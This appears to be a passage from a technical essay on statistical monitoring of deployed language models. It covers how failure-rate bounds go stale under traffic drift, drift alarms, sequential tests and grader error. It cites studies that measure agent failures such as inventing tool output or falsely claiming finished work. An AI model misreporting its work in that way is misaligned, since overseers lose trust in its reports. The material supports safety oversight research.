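Signals is the most useful of these, although its 27 months of data cover July, August and September three times and every other month only twice. WildChat covers a slightly longer period, but the suspension of its GPT-4 chatbot and later automated traffic distort its seasonal pattern. Anthropic first labeled coursework in its November 2025 sample, so the February figure can't be compared with one from a year earlier.

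With only two years of data, a developer can't tell whether the second year was typical. The seasonal pattern may also change. People aged 18 to 24 send a smaller share of ChatGPT's messages than they did in 2024, so school holidays may affect its traffic less than they used to.

### Testing for a peak before it arrives

Suppose tax questions make up 0.5% of a service's conversations on an average day in May and 4% on 14 April. A developer samples 3,000 conversations from one week in May, and about 15 of them are about tax. If the model fails on none of the 15, its failure rate on tax questions could still be as high as 18%.

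If the true failure rate is 2% for tax questions and 0.05% for everything else, the overall rate is 0.06% in May and 0.128% on 14 April. A claim of "under 0.1%" is then false on the day when the most people are asking about tax. The annual average is still about 0.06%, because two days out of 365 barely change it. It does not show the higher rate on the day before the deadline, when some users have no time to check the advice they receive. A developer therefore has to state the period that a bound covers as well as its unit.

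Spreading the test sample over a whole year would remove the bias towards one season but would provide too little evidence about short peaks. Of 3,000 conversations drawn evenly across the year, about 16 would come from the two peak days, and probably at most one of those would concern tax.

A better method is to test the category separately before the peak. In February, the developer could take tax questions from the previous April's logs, update them for the new tax year, and run 3,000 of them. If none fail, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate for tax questions is 0.1%, and it holds whether they make up 0.5% of traffic or 4%. Reviewers would need the current rules to label the answers, since a reply that was correct last year may now be wrong. The developer could prepare the same way for exam periods, the start of term and Valentine's Day.

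For daily and weekly cycles, the developer only needs to sample at all hours and over complete weeks, then check the weekend results separately if the model fails more often on personal questions. The developer doesn't need to repeat the test every weekend, because the same mix of traffic returns each week.

A developer who renews the bound in the first week of every May can measure the trend well but will miss tax season every year. Predictable peaks so support the trigger view, with known dates as the triggers, and weaken the case for any version of the calendar view that samples only one week of traffic per renewal.

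## How fast a bound goes stale

A developer can test tax questions before April because it knows they will become more common. More often, it has an old test and a new mix of tasks, and wants to know what the test still shows about the failure rate. If the model fails as often as before within each category, the developer can calculate an upper limit on the new overall failure rate without running any new tests.

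### The largest growth factor

The overall failure rate is the sum, over all categories, of each category's share of traffic times its failure rate. Write q for a category's share of the test sample, r for its share of current traffic and f for its failure rate:

failure rate at the test = q₁f₁ + q₂f₂ + q₃f₃ + …

failure rate now = r₁f₁ + r₂f₂ + r₃f₃ + …

A category's growth factor is r divided by q. Let M be the largest growth factor of any category. Each term in the second sum is at most M times the matching term in the first, so

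failure rate now ≤ M × failure rate at the test ≤ M × old bound

The 0.1% bound comes from 3,000 tests with no failures. If one category grows from 5% to 50% of traffic and no other category's share grows by a larger factor, M is 10 and the bound rises to 1%.

The true failure rate reaches 1% only in the worst case, where every failure occurs in the growing category. The model would then fail on 2% of that category's prompts, which is 0.1% of all traffic when the category makes up 5% of traffic and 1% when it makes up 50%. The test can't rule this out because only about 150 of the 3,000 prompts came from the category, and 150 prompts without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 2%.

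The new bound keeps its 95% confidence as long as the developer knows M exactly. But M can never be below 1, because one category's share can shrink only if another's grows, so the method can't show that traffic has become safer.

A developer can keep M down as traffic shifts by oversampling the categories it expects to grow. Suppose the 5% category gets 20% of the test prompts. The remaining categories make up 95% of traffic but only 80% of the sample, so M is already 1.19 at launch and the bound starts at 0.119%. In return, the small category can grow to almost 24% of traffic before the bound rises above 0.119%.

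If failure rates within categories also change, the developer has to multiply the bound by that change as well as by M. For example, if conversations become twice as long and the risk per reply stays constant, the failure rate per conversation roughly doubles in every category. With an M of 1.2, a bound of 0.1% per conversation would become about 0.24% (0.1% × 1.2 × 2).

### Uses that the tests never contained

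A use absent from the test has no finite growth factor, because its old share was zero. The test provides no evidence about it, so the developer has to allow for the possibility that the model always fails at it. If such uses reach 0.5% of traffic and the other uses keep their old proportions, the bound rises from 0.1% to about 0.6%.

A few tests of the new use remove most of this increase. After 300 clean prompts, the failure rate on the new use is at most 1%, which adds 0.005 percentage points to the overall bound instead of 0.5. (Each of the two bounds has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the combined claim has at least 90% confidence.)

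The 0.6% is an example of a more general limit based on the total variation distance. This distance is the share of traffic that would have to change category to turn the old mix into the new one:

total variation = ½ × (|r₁ − q₁| + |r₂ − q₂| + |r₃ − q₃| + …)

At worst, the model never failed on the traffic that disappeared and always fails on the traffic that replaced it, so

failure rate now ≤ old bound + total variation

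The total variation bound works for new uses but is very loose for familiar ones. When a category grows from 5% to 50% of traffic, the total variation is 45 percentage points and the bound becomes 45.1%, while the growth factor gives a bound of 1%. The total variation bound is looser because it doesn't use the 150 clean prompts from the growing category, which show that the model can't be failing on most prompts of that kind.

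For rare uses that grow quickly, multiplying by the growth factor can give a looser bound than adding the use's share of traffic. Multiplying a 0.1% bound by the 90-fold growth in internet research on Claude gives 9%. If the developer instead treats internet research as a new use and adds its whole share of 0.27%, the bound is about 0.37%, assuming the other categories kept their proportions. A developer can also combine the methods, multiplying the bound by the largest growth factor among the common categories and adding the shares of rare ones that have grown faster.

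### From growth to a renewal date

If the fastest-growing category doubles its share every d months, its growth factor after t months is 2^(t/d). The developer decides in advance that it will tolerate an increase in the bound by a factor of T. The bound reaches that limit when 2^(t/d) = T, so renewal is due after

t = d × log₂(T) months

| Tolerated increase (T) | Share doubles every 3 months | Every 6 months | Every 12 months |
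|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.8 months | 1.6 months | 3.2 months |
| 1.5 | 1.8 months | 3.5 months | 7 months |
| 2 | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| 4 | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |

A developer gets this tolerance by testing more strictly than its published claim requires. If it runs 6,000 tests with no failures, its bound is 0.05%, and it can claim "under 0.1%" until the growth factor reaches 2. Each further doubling of the number of tests extends the claim by another d months. To cover four doublings of the category's share in advance, the developer would need 48,000 tests with no failures. Four rounds of 6,000, each drawn from the latest traffic, would cover the same period with half as many tests.

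The time is counted from the date users sent the test prompts, which can be well before release. If the prompts are three months old on launch day and the fastest category doubles every six months, M is already 1.4.

Exponential growth also has to end, since a category that starts at 5% of traffic can grow at most 20-fold and one that starts at 35% can't triple. Growth usually slows before it reaches that limit, so the formula sets the renewal date too early. The date is too late if growth speeds up or a category jumps overnight.

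The formula can also give bounds above 100% for tiny categories. A use that starts at 0.001% of traffic and doubles every month has a growth factor of 4,096 after a year, which would turn a 0.1% bound into more than 400%. The use would make up only about 4.1% of traffic by then, so adding its share to the original 0.1% gives a bound of about 4.2%. The developer should apply the formula to the common categories and set a separate limit on the total share of rare and new ones.

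### Growth factors in published data

Anthropic's March report, its June report and the OpenRouter study give growth factors over periods from a few hours to most of a year. Each row shows how a 0.1% bound would change if no other category had grown faster. Another category may well have grown faster, so the values in the last column are minimums.

| Category | Comparison | Growth factor | A 0.1% bound becomes at least |
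|---|---|---|---|
| Personal use of Claude.ai | November 2025 to February 2026 | 1.2 | 0.12% |
| Automated sales outreach through Claude's API | November 2025 to February 2026 | At least 2 | 0.2% |
| Recipe requests to Claude | 6 p.m. compared with the daily average | 2.3 | 0.23% |
| Programming tokens on OpenRouter | Early to late 2025 | About 4.5 | 0.45% |
| Tax questions to Claude | 14 April compared with an average day in May | 8 | 0.8% |

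If personal use kept growing at the same rate, its share would double in about 11 months. A developer who tolerates a doubled bound could then renew it about once a year. The figures from Aubakirova and colleagues imply that programming's share of OpenRouter tokens doubled about every five months. Sales outreach doubled in three months or less.

No doubling time makes sense for the recipe and tax figures in Anthropic's June report, because both shares fall back again.

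The growth factor of 1.2 for personal use looks reassuring partly because the category is so broad. A category's growth factor is the average of its parts' growth factors, weighted by their old shares, so at least one part must have grown at least as fast as the whole. Personal use rose by seven percentage points, from 35% to 42% of conversations. If a part that began as a tenth of personal use, such as sports questions, had accounted for the whole rise, its share of conversations would have tripled from 3.5% to 10.5%.

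Anthropic's March report contains a milder example from a narrower category. Tasks associated with management jobs rose from 3% to 5% of Claude.ai traffic, a factor of about 1.7. The published figures are whole percentages, so the true factor could be anywhere from 1.3 to 2.2. Rounding matters most for small categories, which are also the most likely to have large growth factors.

Narrower categories make M more accurate, but only up to a point. If every distinct prompt had its own category, almost all of today's prompts would be new and the bound would be useless.

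Small samples cause a similar problem even when traffic hasn't changed. If 1,000 tasks each make up 0.1% of traffic, a random sample of 3,000 conversations would miss about 50 of them. A second sample of the same size would contain nearly all of those 50, and they would look new. The developer should therefore estimate shares from a much larger log than the test sample. Using a classifier to label a million conversations by topic costs far less than having reviewers check them for failures.

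### Did failure rates actually move?

A growth factor limits what a developer can claim from an old test, but it doesn't predict the failure rate. Someone has to measure failure rates after release to find out how much they change.

Williams and colleagues did this for four of OpenAI's reasoning models, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations and a GPT-5 model that checked each sampled reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. These are the rates in real traffic for five of them:

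| Failures per 100,000 replies | GPT-5 (Aug–Nov 2025) | GPT-5.1 (Nov–Dec 2025) | GPT-5.2 (Dec 2025–Jan 2026) | GPT-5.4 (March 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disallowed sexual content | 69.4 | 53.0 | 88.7 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 32.0 | 70.4 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 35.2 | 19.7 | 24.9 | 15.9 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 3.7 |

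A claim that under 0.1% of replies contain disallowed sexual content would have been true of the first three models but false of GPT-5.4. The self-harm rate hardly changed until the last release, while the hate rate rose, fell and rose again by factors of two to three. Both the model and the traffic changed between columns, so the table doesn't show which caused the rates to change.

Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, 11 of the 20 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The other nine were steady enough that the old rate was hard to improve on as a forecast. Williams and colleagues compared the forecasts from their simulated deployments with the assumption that the rates would not change. The simulation was closer for eight of those 11 rates, but its average score over all 20 was no better.

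The best evidence on traffic alone comes from Williams and colleagues, who held GPT-5.4 fixed and found at most a 2.5-fold difference between two sets of conversations about six to 15 weeks apart. The largest change in real traffic between the two models was bigger, a 5.6-fold rise in extremist content from a very low base.

Some of that 2.5-fold change may be noise. If a failure occurs five times in 100,000 replies, a sample of 200,000 contains about ten cases, and two such samples will differ by a factor of two or more roughly one time in eight. Some may also come from the models, because GPT-5.2 wrote the earlier replies in one set of conversations and GPT-5.4 wrote them in the other. But the study left out file attachments, business accounts, the API and Codex, where use has probably changed more than in ordinary chat.

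Even so, a factor of 2.5 is more than the published topic shares would suggest. The shares of ChatGPT's broad topics change slowly, and the share for seeking information took 26 months to grow by a factor of 1.21. A developer who calculated M from those shares would probably have allowed for an increase by a factor of well under 1.5 over a few weeks. If the largest change was a real increase, the developer's bound would have failed for at least one kind of misbehaviour, because the prompts within each topic had become more likely to cause it.

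In weekly data, the rate for a typical category of misbehaviour varied more within one model's deployment than between models, but rates for the most variable categories varied more between models. Williams and colleagues had drawn prompts from a long window to cover more uses and smooth out seasonal effects. After seeing these results, they suspected that the latest traffic would have given better forecasts.

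In its summary of the study, OpenAI reports a median forecasting error of a factor of 1.5, with the worst errors around tenfold. It also reports that the experiments could not measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages. Nobody has published evidence on whether the rates of rarer failures drift.

### Testing on prompts that are two or three years old

WildChat provides a much harsher test of an old sample. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) took about 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024 and had five recent OpenAI models write a new final reply to each. They compared the rates of 19 kinds of failure in these replies with the rates in each model's real ChatGPT traffic.

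For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the old prompts predicted real failure rates to within a factor of about three on average. Across all five models, 95% of predictions were within a factor of 11. In the comparison by Williams and colleagues, predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent ChatGPT conversations. Two or three years of drift, a different website and different users together added surprisingly little to the average error.

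An average error of threefold is still large for a safety claim, since a bound of 0.1% might have to be 0.3%. Sheahan and Carroll also report that six kinds of failure connected with agents and tools, such as inventing a tool's output or claiming to have finished work, had errors about 37 times as large as the others. That is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6-fold for a group of eight misalignment categories that includes all six. One extreme ratio can dominate an average of this kind, so the finding that errors were larger for these six is more reliable than the 37-fold figure.

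The direction makes sense because about two thirds of the sampled WildChat conversations had at most two user messages, and few resembled agentic work. Old chat prompts may still be useful for estimating how often a model produces hateful text, but almost useless for estimating how often it misreports its own work.

### Mental-health estimates and system cards

In its October 2025 figures on sensitive conversations, OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. It reported only relative changes in how often the model answers such messages badly in real traffic. After an update to GPT-5, inadequate responses fell by an estimated 65% for self-harm and for severe mental-health symptoms, and by about 80% for emotional reliance on the chatbot.

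Because the update cut inadequate responses by 65%, the share of such messages could grow 2.9-fold before inadequate responses were as common as before. For emotional reliance, the share could grow fivefold. But later models can undo an improvement. Williams and colleagues found 12.6 failures per 100,000 replies involving emotional reliance with GPT-5.2 and 32.1 with GPT-5.4. These were reasoning models, whereas the October update was to ChatGPT's default model, so their figures and the October ones don't form one series.

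Multiplying the 0.05% of messages by a failure rate gives a rough check on the 3.7 to 5.6 failures per 100,000 that Williams and colleagues measured. On OpenAI's test set of difficult self-harm conversations, the updated model gave unsatisfactory answers 9% of the time, which would mean 4.5 failures per 100,000 messages. The agreement may be a coincidence, because the definitions differ and the test cases were unusually hard. OpenAI also warns that its estimates may change significantly as its methods and its users' behaviour change, so a higher figure next year wouldn't by itself show drift.

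System cards, the safety reports that companies publish with new models, mostly give failure rates on hard cases. In the addendum to its GPT-5 system card, OpenAI writes that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic." According to Williams and colleagues, 6.7% of replies to the difficult sexual-content prompts in the 2026 card for GPT-5.4 were unsafe, about 60 times the rate in real traffic. For non-violent wrongdoing, the card's rate was 0%, while real traffic contained 11.4 failures per 100,000 replies.

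Hard prompts were also a poor guide to whether failures would become more or less common. Across three releases, Williams and colleagues found 13 changes in failure rate of at least 1.5-fold in the categories that the system cards cover. The cards' hard prompts predicted the direction of seven, little better than chance, while simulated deployments predicted 12. The cards' prompts never had the same distribution as ordinary traffic, so a developer can't multiply a card's failure rate by a growth factor and expect a realistic result.

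### Forecasting failures too rare for the test

Even if the task mix and the failure rate stay the same, a service with more traffic receives more unusual prompts, and some may be far more dangerous than anything in the test. Jones and colleagues developed a method to forecast how dangerous the worst prompts will be.

The zero-failure bound uses only whether each prompt passed or failed. Jones and colleagues instead estimate each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that the model produces the harmful behaviour in response. A prompt that the model refuses 9,999 times out of 10,000 would almost certainly pass an ordinary test, but it is much riskier than one the model always refuses.

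They then look at how the highest probabilities increase with the number of prompts. Let Q(n) be the probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. They convert it to a score:

ψ(n) = −log(−log Q(n))

If the extreme values follow a Gumbel distribution, a standard model for the largest of many random values, the score rises linearly with the logarithm of n, the number of prompts. Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger n.

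In this invented example, the riskiest prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of 0.0001% (10⁻⁶) and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of 0.01% (10⁻⁴), so the exponent shrinks by a third. If it shrinks by a third with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts, the riskiest prompt in 10,000 will have a probability of about 0.2%, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 1.7%. A test of 1,000 prompts would probably record no failures.

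Jones and colleagues tested the method on prompts asking for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. A Claude model without safety training wrote 100,000 prompts for each, so the researchers could check forecasts from small samples against much larger ones. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all sample sizes, forecasts were that close 72% of the time. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the prompts instead of only the most dangerous ones.

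Forecasts of the chance of at least one failure were less accurate. With 1,000 test prompts, the typical error was about 1.3 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 20. In most of these experiments, the researchers measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because that takes much less work than generating and checking many full answers. In a smaller experiment with full answers, they correctly predicted three times out of four whether any prompt would succeed more than half the time.

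Like the zero-failure bound, the method assumes that the distribution of prompts stays the same. The growth factor can partly correct for changes. If no category's share of traffic has grown by more than a factor of M, and prompts within each category are as risky as before, then prompts at any given level of risk are at most M times as common as they were. The worst of 10,000 current prompts should therefore be no worse than the forecast for 10,000 × M old prompts. If M is 10, a forecast for 100,000 old prompts would cover only 10,000 new ones.

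This correction doesn't work against attackers who adapt to the model, because they write prompts that the old distribution didn't contain. Jones and colleagues tested only attackers who do not adapt. They suggest running the forecasts continuously on live traffic, because fresh prompts would make the forecasts less vulnerable to drift. A developer could then see elicitation probabilities rising before the first failure.

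Traffic alone has a small effect over a few weeks, which is the best evidence so far for the per-model view. Growth factors of two or more within three months support the calendar view, and the eightfold rise in tax questions supports the trigger view.

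## Detecting drift and deciding when to test again

A developer can set a renewal date from a category's doubling time only if growth is steady. To catch other shifts, the developer needs an input alarm or a risk alarm. An input alarm sounds when current prompts differ too much from the test prompts. A risk alarm sounds when the failure rate estimated from reviewed live conversations is too high. Input alarms are easier to run because nobody has to judge the model's replies, but they can't show whether the model fails more often. Risk alarms can, but they need many reviewed conversations when failures are rare.

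### Counting prompts by category

The simplest input alarm is a chi-squared test on category counts. Suppose health questions made up 300 of 3,000 test prompts and make up 360 of 3,000 current ones. If the true share had stayed the same, the developer would expect about 330 in each sample. The test squares each gap between the actual and expected counts, divides by the expected count and adds the results:

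30²/330 + 30²/330 + 30²/2,670 + 30²/2,670 ≈ 6.1

The last two terms cover the prompts about other subjects. Chance alone gives a total above 3.84 in only 5% of such comparisons. This total is higher than that, so the test flags drift. With 24 categories instead of two, the threshold would be about 35.

With a large enough log, this test detects changes too small to matter. In two samples of a million prompts each, a rise from 10% to 10.1% would set off the alarm. A developer with that much data should base the threshold on the size of the change, such as the largest growth factor it can tolerate.

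*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared several methods for detecting changes in a model's inputs, using small images of handwritten digits and everyday objects. The researchers altered the set of new images, for example by adding noise, rotating images or removing most of one category, and recorded how often each method detected the change.

| Method | 100 new images | 1,000 new images | 10,000 new images |
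|---|---|---|---|
| Category counts | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| Category probabilities | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Classifier trained to tell old from new | 21% | 51% | 67% |
| Maximum mean discrepancy, best version | 43% | 61% | Not run |

The second method uses the same image classifier as the first but keeps its probabilities instead of only its top choice. A topic classifier for prompts could work the same way. If it used to assign a 95% probability to chemistry for the prompts it labeled as chemistry, and now assigns only 60%, the count for chemistry stays the same, but the prompts have probably changed.

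The percentages depend on which alterations Rabanser and colleagues chose, and some of those alterations were almost invisible. The ranking may also differ for text, which they left to future work.

### Training a classifier to tell old prompts from new

A developer can also detect changes that no list of categories covers by training a classifier to tell test prompts from current ones. The developer takes 1,000 of each, trains the classifier on half of each set, and measures its accuracy on the other half. If the two sets come from the same distribution, the classifier's expected accuracy is 50%, and it would get more than about 52.6% of the 1,000 held-out prompts right only 5% of the time. The developer therefore treats a higher score as a sign that traffic has changed.

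The score also gives a rough measure of the shift. The best possible accuracy is 50% plus half the total variation distance between the two sets, so an accuracy of 60% means the distance is at least about 20 percentage points. The distance could be much larger, because a better classifier might find more differences. To keep using an old bound, the developer needs an upper limit on the distance, which this method can't provide.

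The classifier can also rank current prompts by how confidently it labels them "new", so the developer can read the top of the list to see what has changed. Rabanser and colleagues judged whether a shift was harmful by checking the image model's answers on the top-ranked images. They needed 100 to 1,000 times fewer labelled images than the whole sample contained.

One of the detected shifts was harmless. The standard training and test sets for handwritten digits are supposed to be a random split, but the detector still flagged a difference between them. The sixes in the training set leaned slightly further to the right, which had no real effect on the model's accuracy.

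### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares two sets of prompts without training a classifier on them. As with MAUVE, software first converts each prompt into a list of numbers, called an embedding. A formula then scores the similarity of any two prompts, from near 0 for unrelated ones to 1 for identical ones. The squared MMD is

average similarity among old prompts + average similarity among new prompts − 2 × average similarity between old and new

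If both sets come from the same source, the averages roughly cancel out. If they are 0.30 among old prompts, 0.34 among new ones and 0.29 between the two, the result is 0.30 + 0.34 − 2 × 0.29 = 0.06. The developer then does the same calculation for many pairs of batches of old prompts and checks whether 0.06 is above the value that only 5% of those pairs exceed.

Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, used MMD to detect people who send a model large numbers of queries to train a copy of it. They mixed such queries with normal ones in batches of 1,500. The detector flagged 59% of batches when 5% of the queries came from attackers, 93.7% when 10% did, and all batches when 25% or more did. It also flagged 0.3% of normal batches. Another method, which scores each query separately by its distance from normal ones, flagged 70.5% of the batches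 with 5% attack queries, but also 14.2% of normal batches.

A chatbot developer would probably get worse results. Most of the normal queries came from narrow datasets, such as film reviews or news articles, where an attacker's queries may stand out more than in general chat. The normal test batches also came from the same datasets as the reference batches, so the 0.3% false alarm rate doesn't account for weekends, holidays or harmless drift.

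The amount of drift detected also depends on the measure used. For the WildChat prompts where MAUVE showed a large shift, *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* found that perplexity, which measures how well a language model predicts a text, stayed closer to its value for random splits.

### Rare dangerous uses

All of these methods can miss growth in a small category that causes most of the harm. Suppose a dangerous use grows from 0.1% to 0.3% of traffic. In a sample of 1,000 prompts, the expected number of dangerous prompts rises from one to three. Even without growth, about 8% of samples would contain three or more. After the growth, about one sample in five would still contain one or none.

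If all of the model's failures come from this use, its overall failure rate has tripled. But only 0.2% of traffic has changed, and the MMD alarm missed two batches in five when 5% of the queries came from attackers. *DriftGuard* (2026), a paper on moderating toxic content, also warns that global measures of drift can hide changes in high-risk regions of the data. It combines a global measure with separate monitors for harmful content and model risk.

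The developer can instead run a classifier for the dangerous use over a much larger log. In 100,000 prompts, the expected number of dangerous ones rises from 100 to 300, which is far more than chance would explain. However, the classifier's mistakes reduce the measured growth more for a rare use than for a broad topic. If it catches every dangerous prompt but also flags 1% of harmless ones, the number of flagged prompts rises from about 1,100 to 1,300. The developer would still detect the change but would measure growth of about 1.2 times instead of 3.

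### Counting failures in live conversations

A risk alarm doesn't depend on knowing which use has grown. Suppose reviewers read 2,000 random conversations each period, and the alarm sounds if they find six or more failures.

| True failure rate | Expected failures | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2 | 2% |
| 0.2% | 4 | 21% |
| 0.3% | 6 | 55% |
| 0.5% | 10 | 93% |

This alarm works well for a fivefold rise but misses a doubling about four times in five. Lowering the threshold to four failures would catch 99% of fivefold rises, but the alarm would also go off in about 14% of normal periods. To detect a doubling as reliably as the original rule detects a fivefold rise, reviewers would have to read about 18,000 conversations per period.

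A period without an alarm doesn't show that the bound still holds. If reviewers find two failures in 2,000 conversations, the alarm doesn't go off, but the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.31%. The alarm goes off only when there is strong evidence that the rate has risen, so its absence isn't the strong evidence required to claim that the rate is still under 0.1%.

### Why repeated checks cause false alarms

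A 2% false-alarm rate applies to one period. If the true rate stays at 0.1%, a developer that checks a new sample every month has about an 18% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. With weekly samples of the same size, the chance is about 58%.

Repeatedly checking one growing sample has a similar effect. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) explains that, with an ordinary test, "peeking invalidates the test". Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) simulated this in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, using an ordinary confidence bound that should be wrong 10% of the time. It was wrong about that often when they checked it once, at a sample size chosen beforehand. But when they recalculated it as data arrived, up to 1,000 observations, the chance that it had been wrong at least once soon exceeded 10%.

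The developer could divide the permitted error among the checks, for example by assigning half of it to the first check, a quarter to the second, and so on. If the total permitted error is 10%, the tenth check gets only about 0.01%. Podkopaev and Ramdas found that with this scheme the bound didn't become tighter as more data arrived. A scheme that reduces each check's share more slowly did better but was still much more conservative than a method designed for continuous use.

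Such methods, called sequential tests, can work like a series of bets. The developer starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets against the claim that the failure rate is at most 0.1%. Each failure multiplies the stake by 5, and each conversation without one multiplies it by about 0.996. Each multiplier is the probability of that outcome at a failure rate of 0.5% divided by its probability at 0.1%. If the true rate is 0.1%, the stake stays the same on average, and Ville's inequality limits the chance that it ever reaches 20 to at most one in 20. The developer can therefore check after every conversation and raise an alarm if the stake reaches 20, with a total false-alarm risk of at most 5%.

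If the failure rate is 0.5% from the start, this alarm sounds after about 900 conversations on average. If the true rate is 0.2% and the multipliers are chosen for that rate, it takes about 8,400.

A confidence sequence applies the same principle to estimates. It gives an interval for the failure rate after each new observation, and at 95% confidence there is at most a 5% chance that any of these intervals will ever miss the true rate.

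### Sounding the alarm only for harmful shifts

Podkopaev and Ramdas use confidence sequences to ignore shifts that do little or no harm. The developer takes these steps:

1. Calculate an upper bound, U, on the failure rate in the original test.
2. Choose a tolerance, ε, for how much the failure rate may rise.
3. Update a lower bound, L, on the live failure rate as reviewers label conversations.
4. Sound the alarm if L > U + ε.

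The chance of ever sounding a false alarm is at most the sum of the two bounds' error rates. For example, 3,000 tests with no failures give a U of about 0.12% at 97.5% confidence. With a tolerance of 0.08 percentage points, the alarm sounds when L exceeds 0.2%. If L also has 97.5% confidence, the chance of ever sounding a false alarm is at most 5%. The developer can also use a relative tolerance, such as a doubling, or a fixed limit that doesn't depend on the old test.

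In one experiment, Podkopaev and Ramdas gave an image model handwritten digits that were blurred, moved sideways or covered with zigzag lines. Only the moved digits consistently set off the alarm, although people would probably find them the easiest to read. An alarm that monitored inputs could have gone off for all three changes, and a developer judging the harm by eye might have ignored the moved digits.

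The choice of bound formula matters more when failures are rare. Podkopaev and Ramdas used tolerances of 5% or 10% in their experiments. Hoeffding's inequality, the simplest formula they considered, gives an upper bound of 2.2% after 3,000 tests with no failures, over 20 times the exact bound.

Traffic may also keep drifting during monitoring, so the method tracks the average failure rate since monitoring began. In a simulation where the mix of cases worsened in steps, the method consistently detected the harmful rise. But an average over a long period responds slowly to a late change. If the failure rate is 0.1% for a year and then jumps to 0.5%, the average takes four months to pass 0.2%, even if the developer knows every rate exactly.

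The betting test has the same weakness. After 10,000 conversations at a failure rate of 0.1%, the stake would typically be less than a billionth of its starting value, and detecting a rise to 0.5% would then take nearly 7,000 more conversations.

Podkopaev and Ramdas describe one remedy, which is to start a new test at every observation and sound the alarm when any of the tests does. This guarantees only a minimum average time between false alarms, equal to 1 divided by each test's error rate. With a 5% error rate, the average could be as short as 20 conversations. To raise it to at least 100,000, each test needs an error rate of 0.001%, so the stake must reach 100,000 instead of 20. Detecting a rise in the failure rate to 0.5% would then take up to about 3,000 conversations on average, no matter when the rise happened.

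CUSUM, a much older method, also prevents a long stable period from hiding a later change. It adds up the evidence for a rise but never lets the total fall below zero. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) applies CUSUM to a language model's stream of decisions, alongside a chi-squared test on the latest 50. It sets the thresholds by simulation so that at most 5% of streams without a shift produce an alarm.

Researchers disagree about whether an alarm should track the failure rate directly. In *WATCH*, Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) argue that methods that track it, like Podkopaev and Ramdas's, tend to detect harmful shifts more slowly than conformal test martingales, which accumulate evidence of change from how unusual each new example is compared with earlier ones. Podkopaev and Ramdas had found that such a martingale behaved much the same in a slow harmless drift as in a slow harmful one. *WATCH* partly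 answers this objection by reweighting the old data to allow for mild shifts. Tracking the failure rate suits a published failure-rate bound because the alarm and the bound then use the same unit.

### When reviewers or automated graders make mistakes

Using another language model as a grader makes large samples affordable, but its errors can outnumber the real failures. If the true failure rate is 0.1%, and the grader catches 80% of failures but wrongly flags 0.5% of good conversations, it will report a rate of about 0.58%. It would flag about 12 of the 2,000 conversations in each period, so the six-failure alarm would sound almost every time.

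*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) studies changes in models rather than in traffic. It criticises most work on such drift for reporting rates scored by another model without analysing that grader's errors. A developer can't just subtract the grader's usual error, because the error may change with traffic. For example, a grader that wrongly flags many medical conversations will report more failures when health questions become more common.

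Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, keep correcting the grader with a small number of true labels. In its basic form, the estimate is

failure rate = grader's rate on the large sample + (true rate − grader's rate on the small sample)

For example, a grader flags 0.4% of 20,000 conversations. In another 2,000 conversations, it flags 0.5%, while human reviewers find failures in 0.2%. The estimated failure rate is 0.4% + (0.2% − 0.5%) = 0.1%. This is lower than the reviewers' 0.2% because their smaller sample happened to contain a higher share of flagged conversations. The correction works even with a poor grader, but a good one makes the estimate more precise.

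Zhang and colleagues extended the alarm of Podkopaev and Ramdas with this correction and tested it on a small language model answering exam-style questions. At each step, the monitor received one question with its true answer and 15 without. From step 200, the researchers added questions that the model couldn't answer correctly, and the average error rate passed the permitted level at step 280. The corrected alarm sounded at about step 500, compared with about step 530 for an alarm that used only the true answers.

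The gain was therefore modest, and the alarm still sounded about 220 steps, or 3,500 questions, after the limit was crossed. The delay was shorter with better graders. Each question also had a known correct answer, whereas reviewers of real conversations may disagree about what counts as a failure.

Human reviewers' standards can change too. If reviewers become stricter, the measured failure rate rises even if the model and its traffic stay the same. To detect this, the developer can mix some previously labeled conversations into each batch without telling the reviewers, then compare the new labels with the old ones. The same check works for a new version of an automated grader.

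### Seasons and delays

Regular cycles in usage can cause false alarms about input drift. Because personal use of Claude rises at weekends, an alarm that compares each day with a weekday sample would sound every Saturday. The developer should compare Saturdays with earlier Saturdays, and each tax season with the previous one. Comparing earlier Saturdays with each other would also give a more realistic alarm threshold than comparing random halves of one sample.

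The reference sample should otherwise stay fixed until the developer renews the bound, or the alarm will miss slow drift.

A risk alarm shouldn't allow for seasonal changes in the same way, because a failure rate above the stated bound makes the claim false even if the rate normally rises at that time of year.

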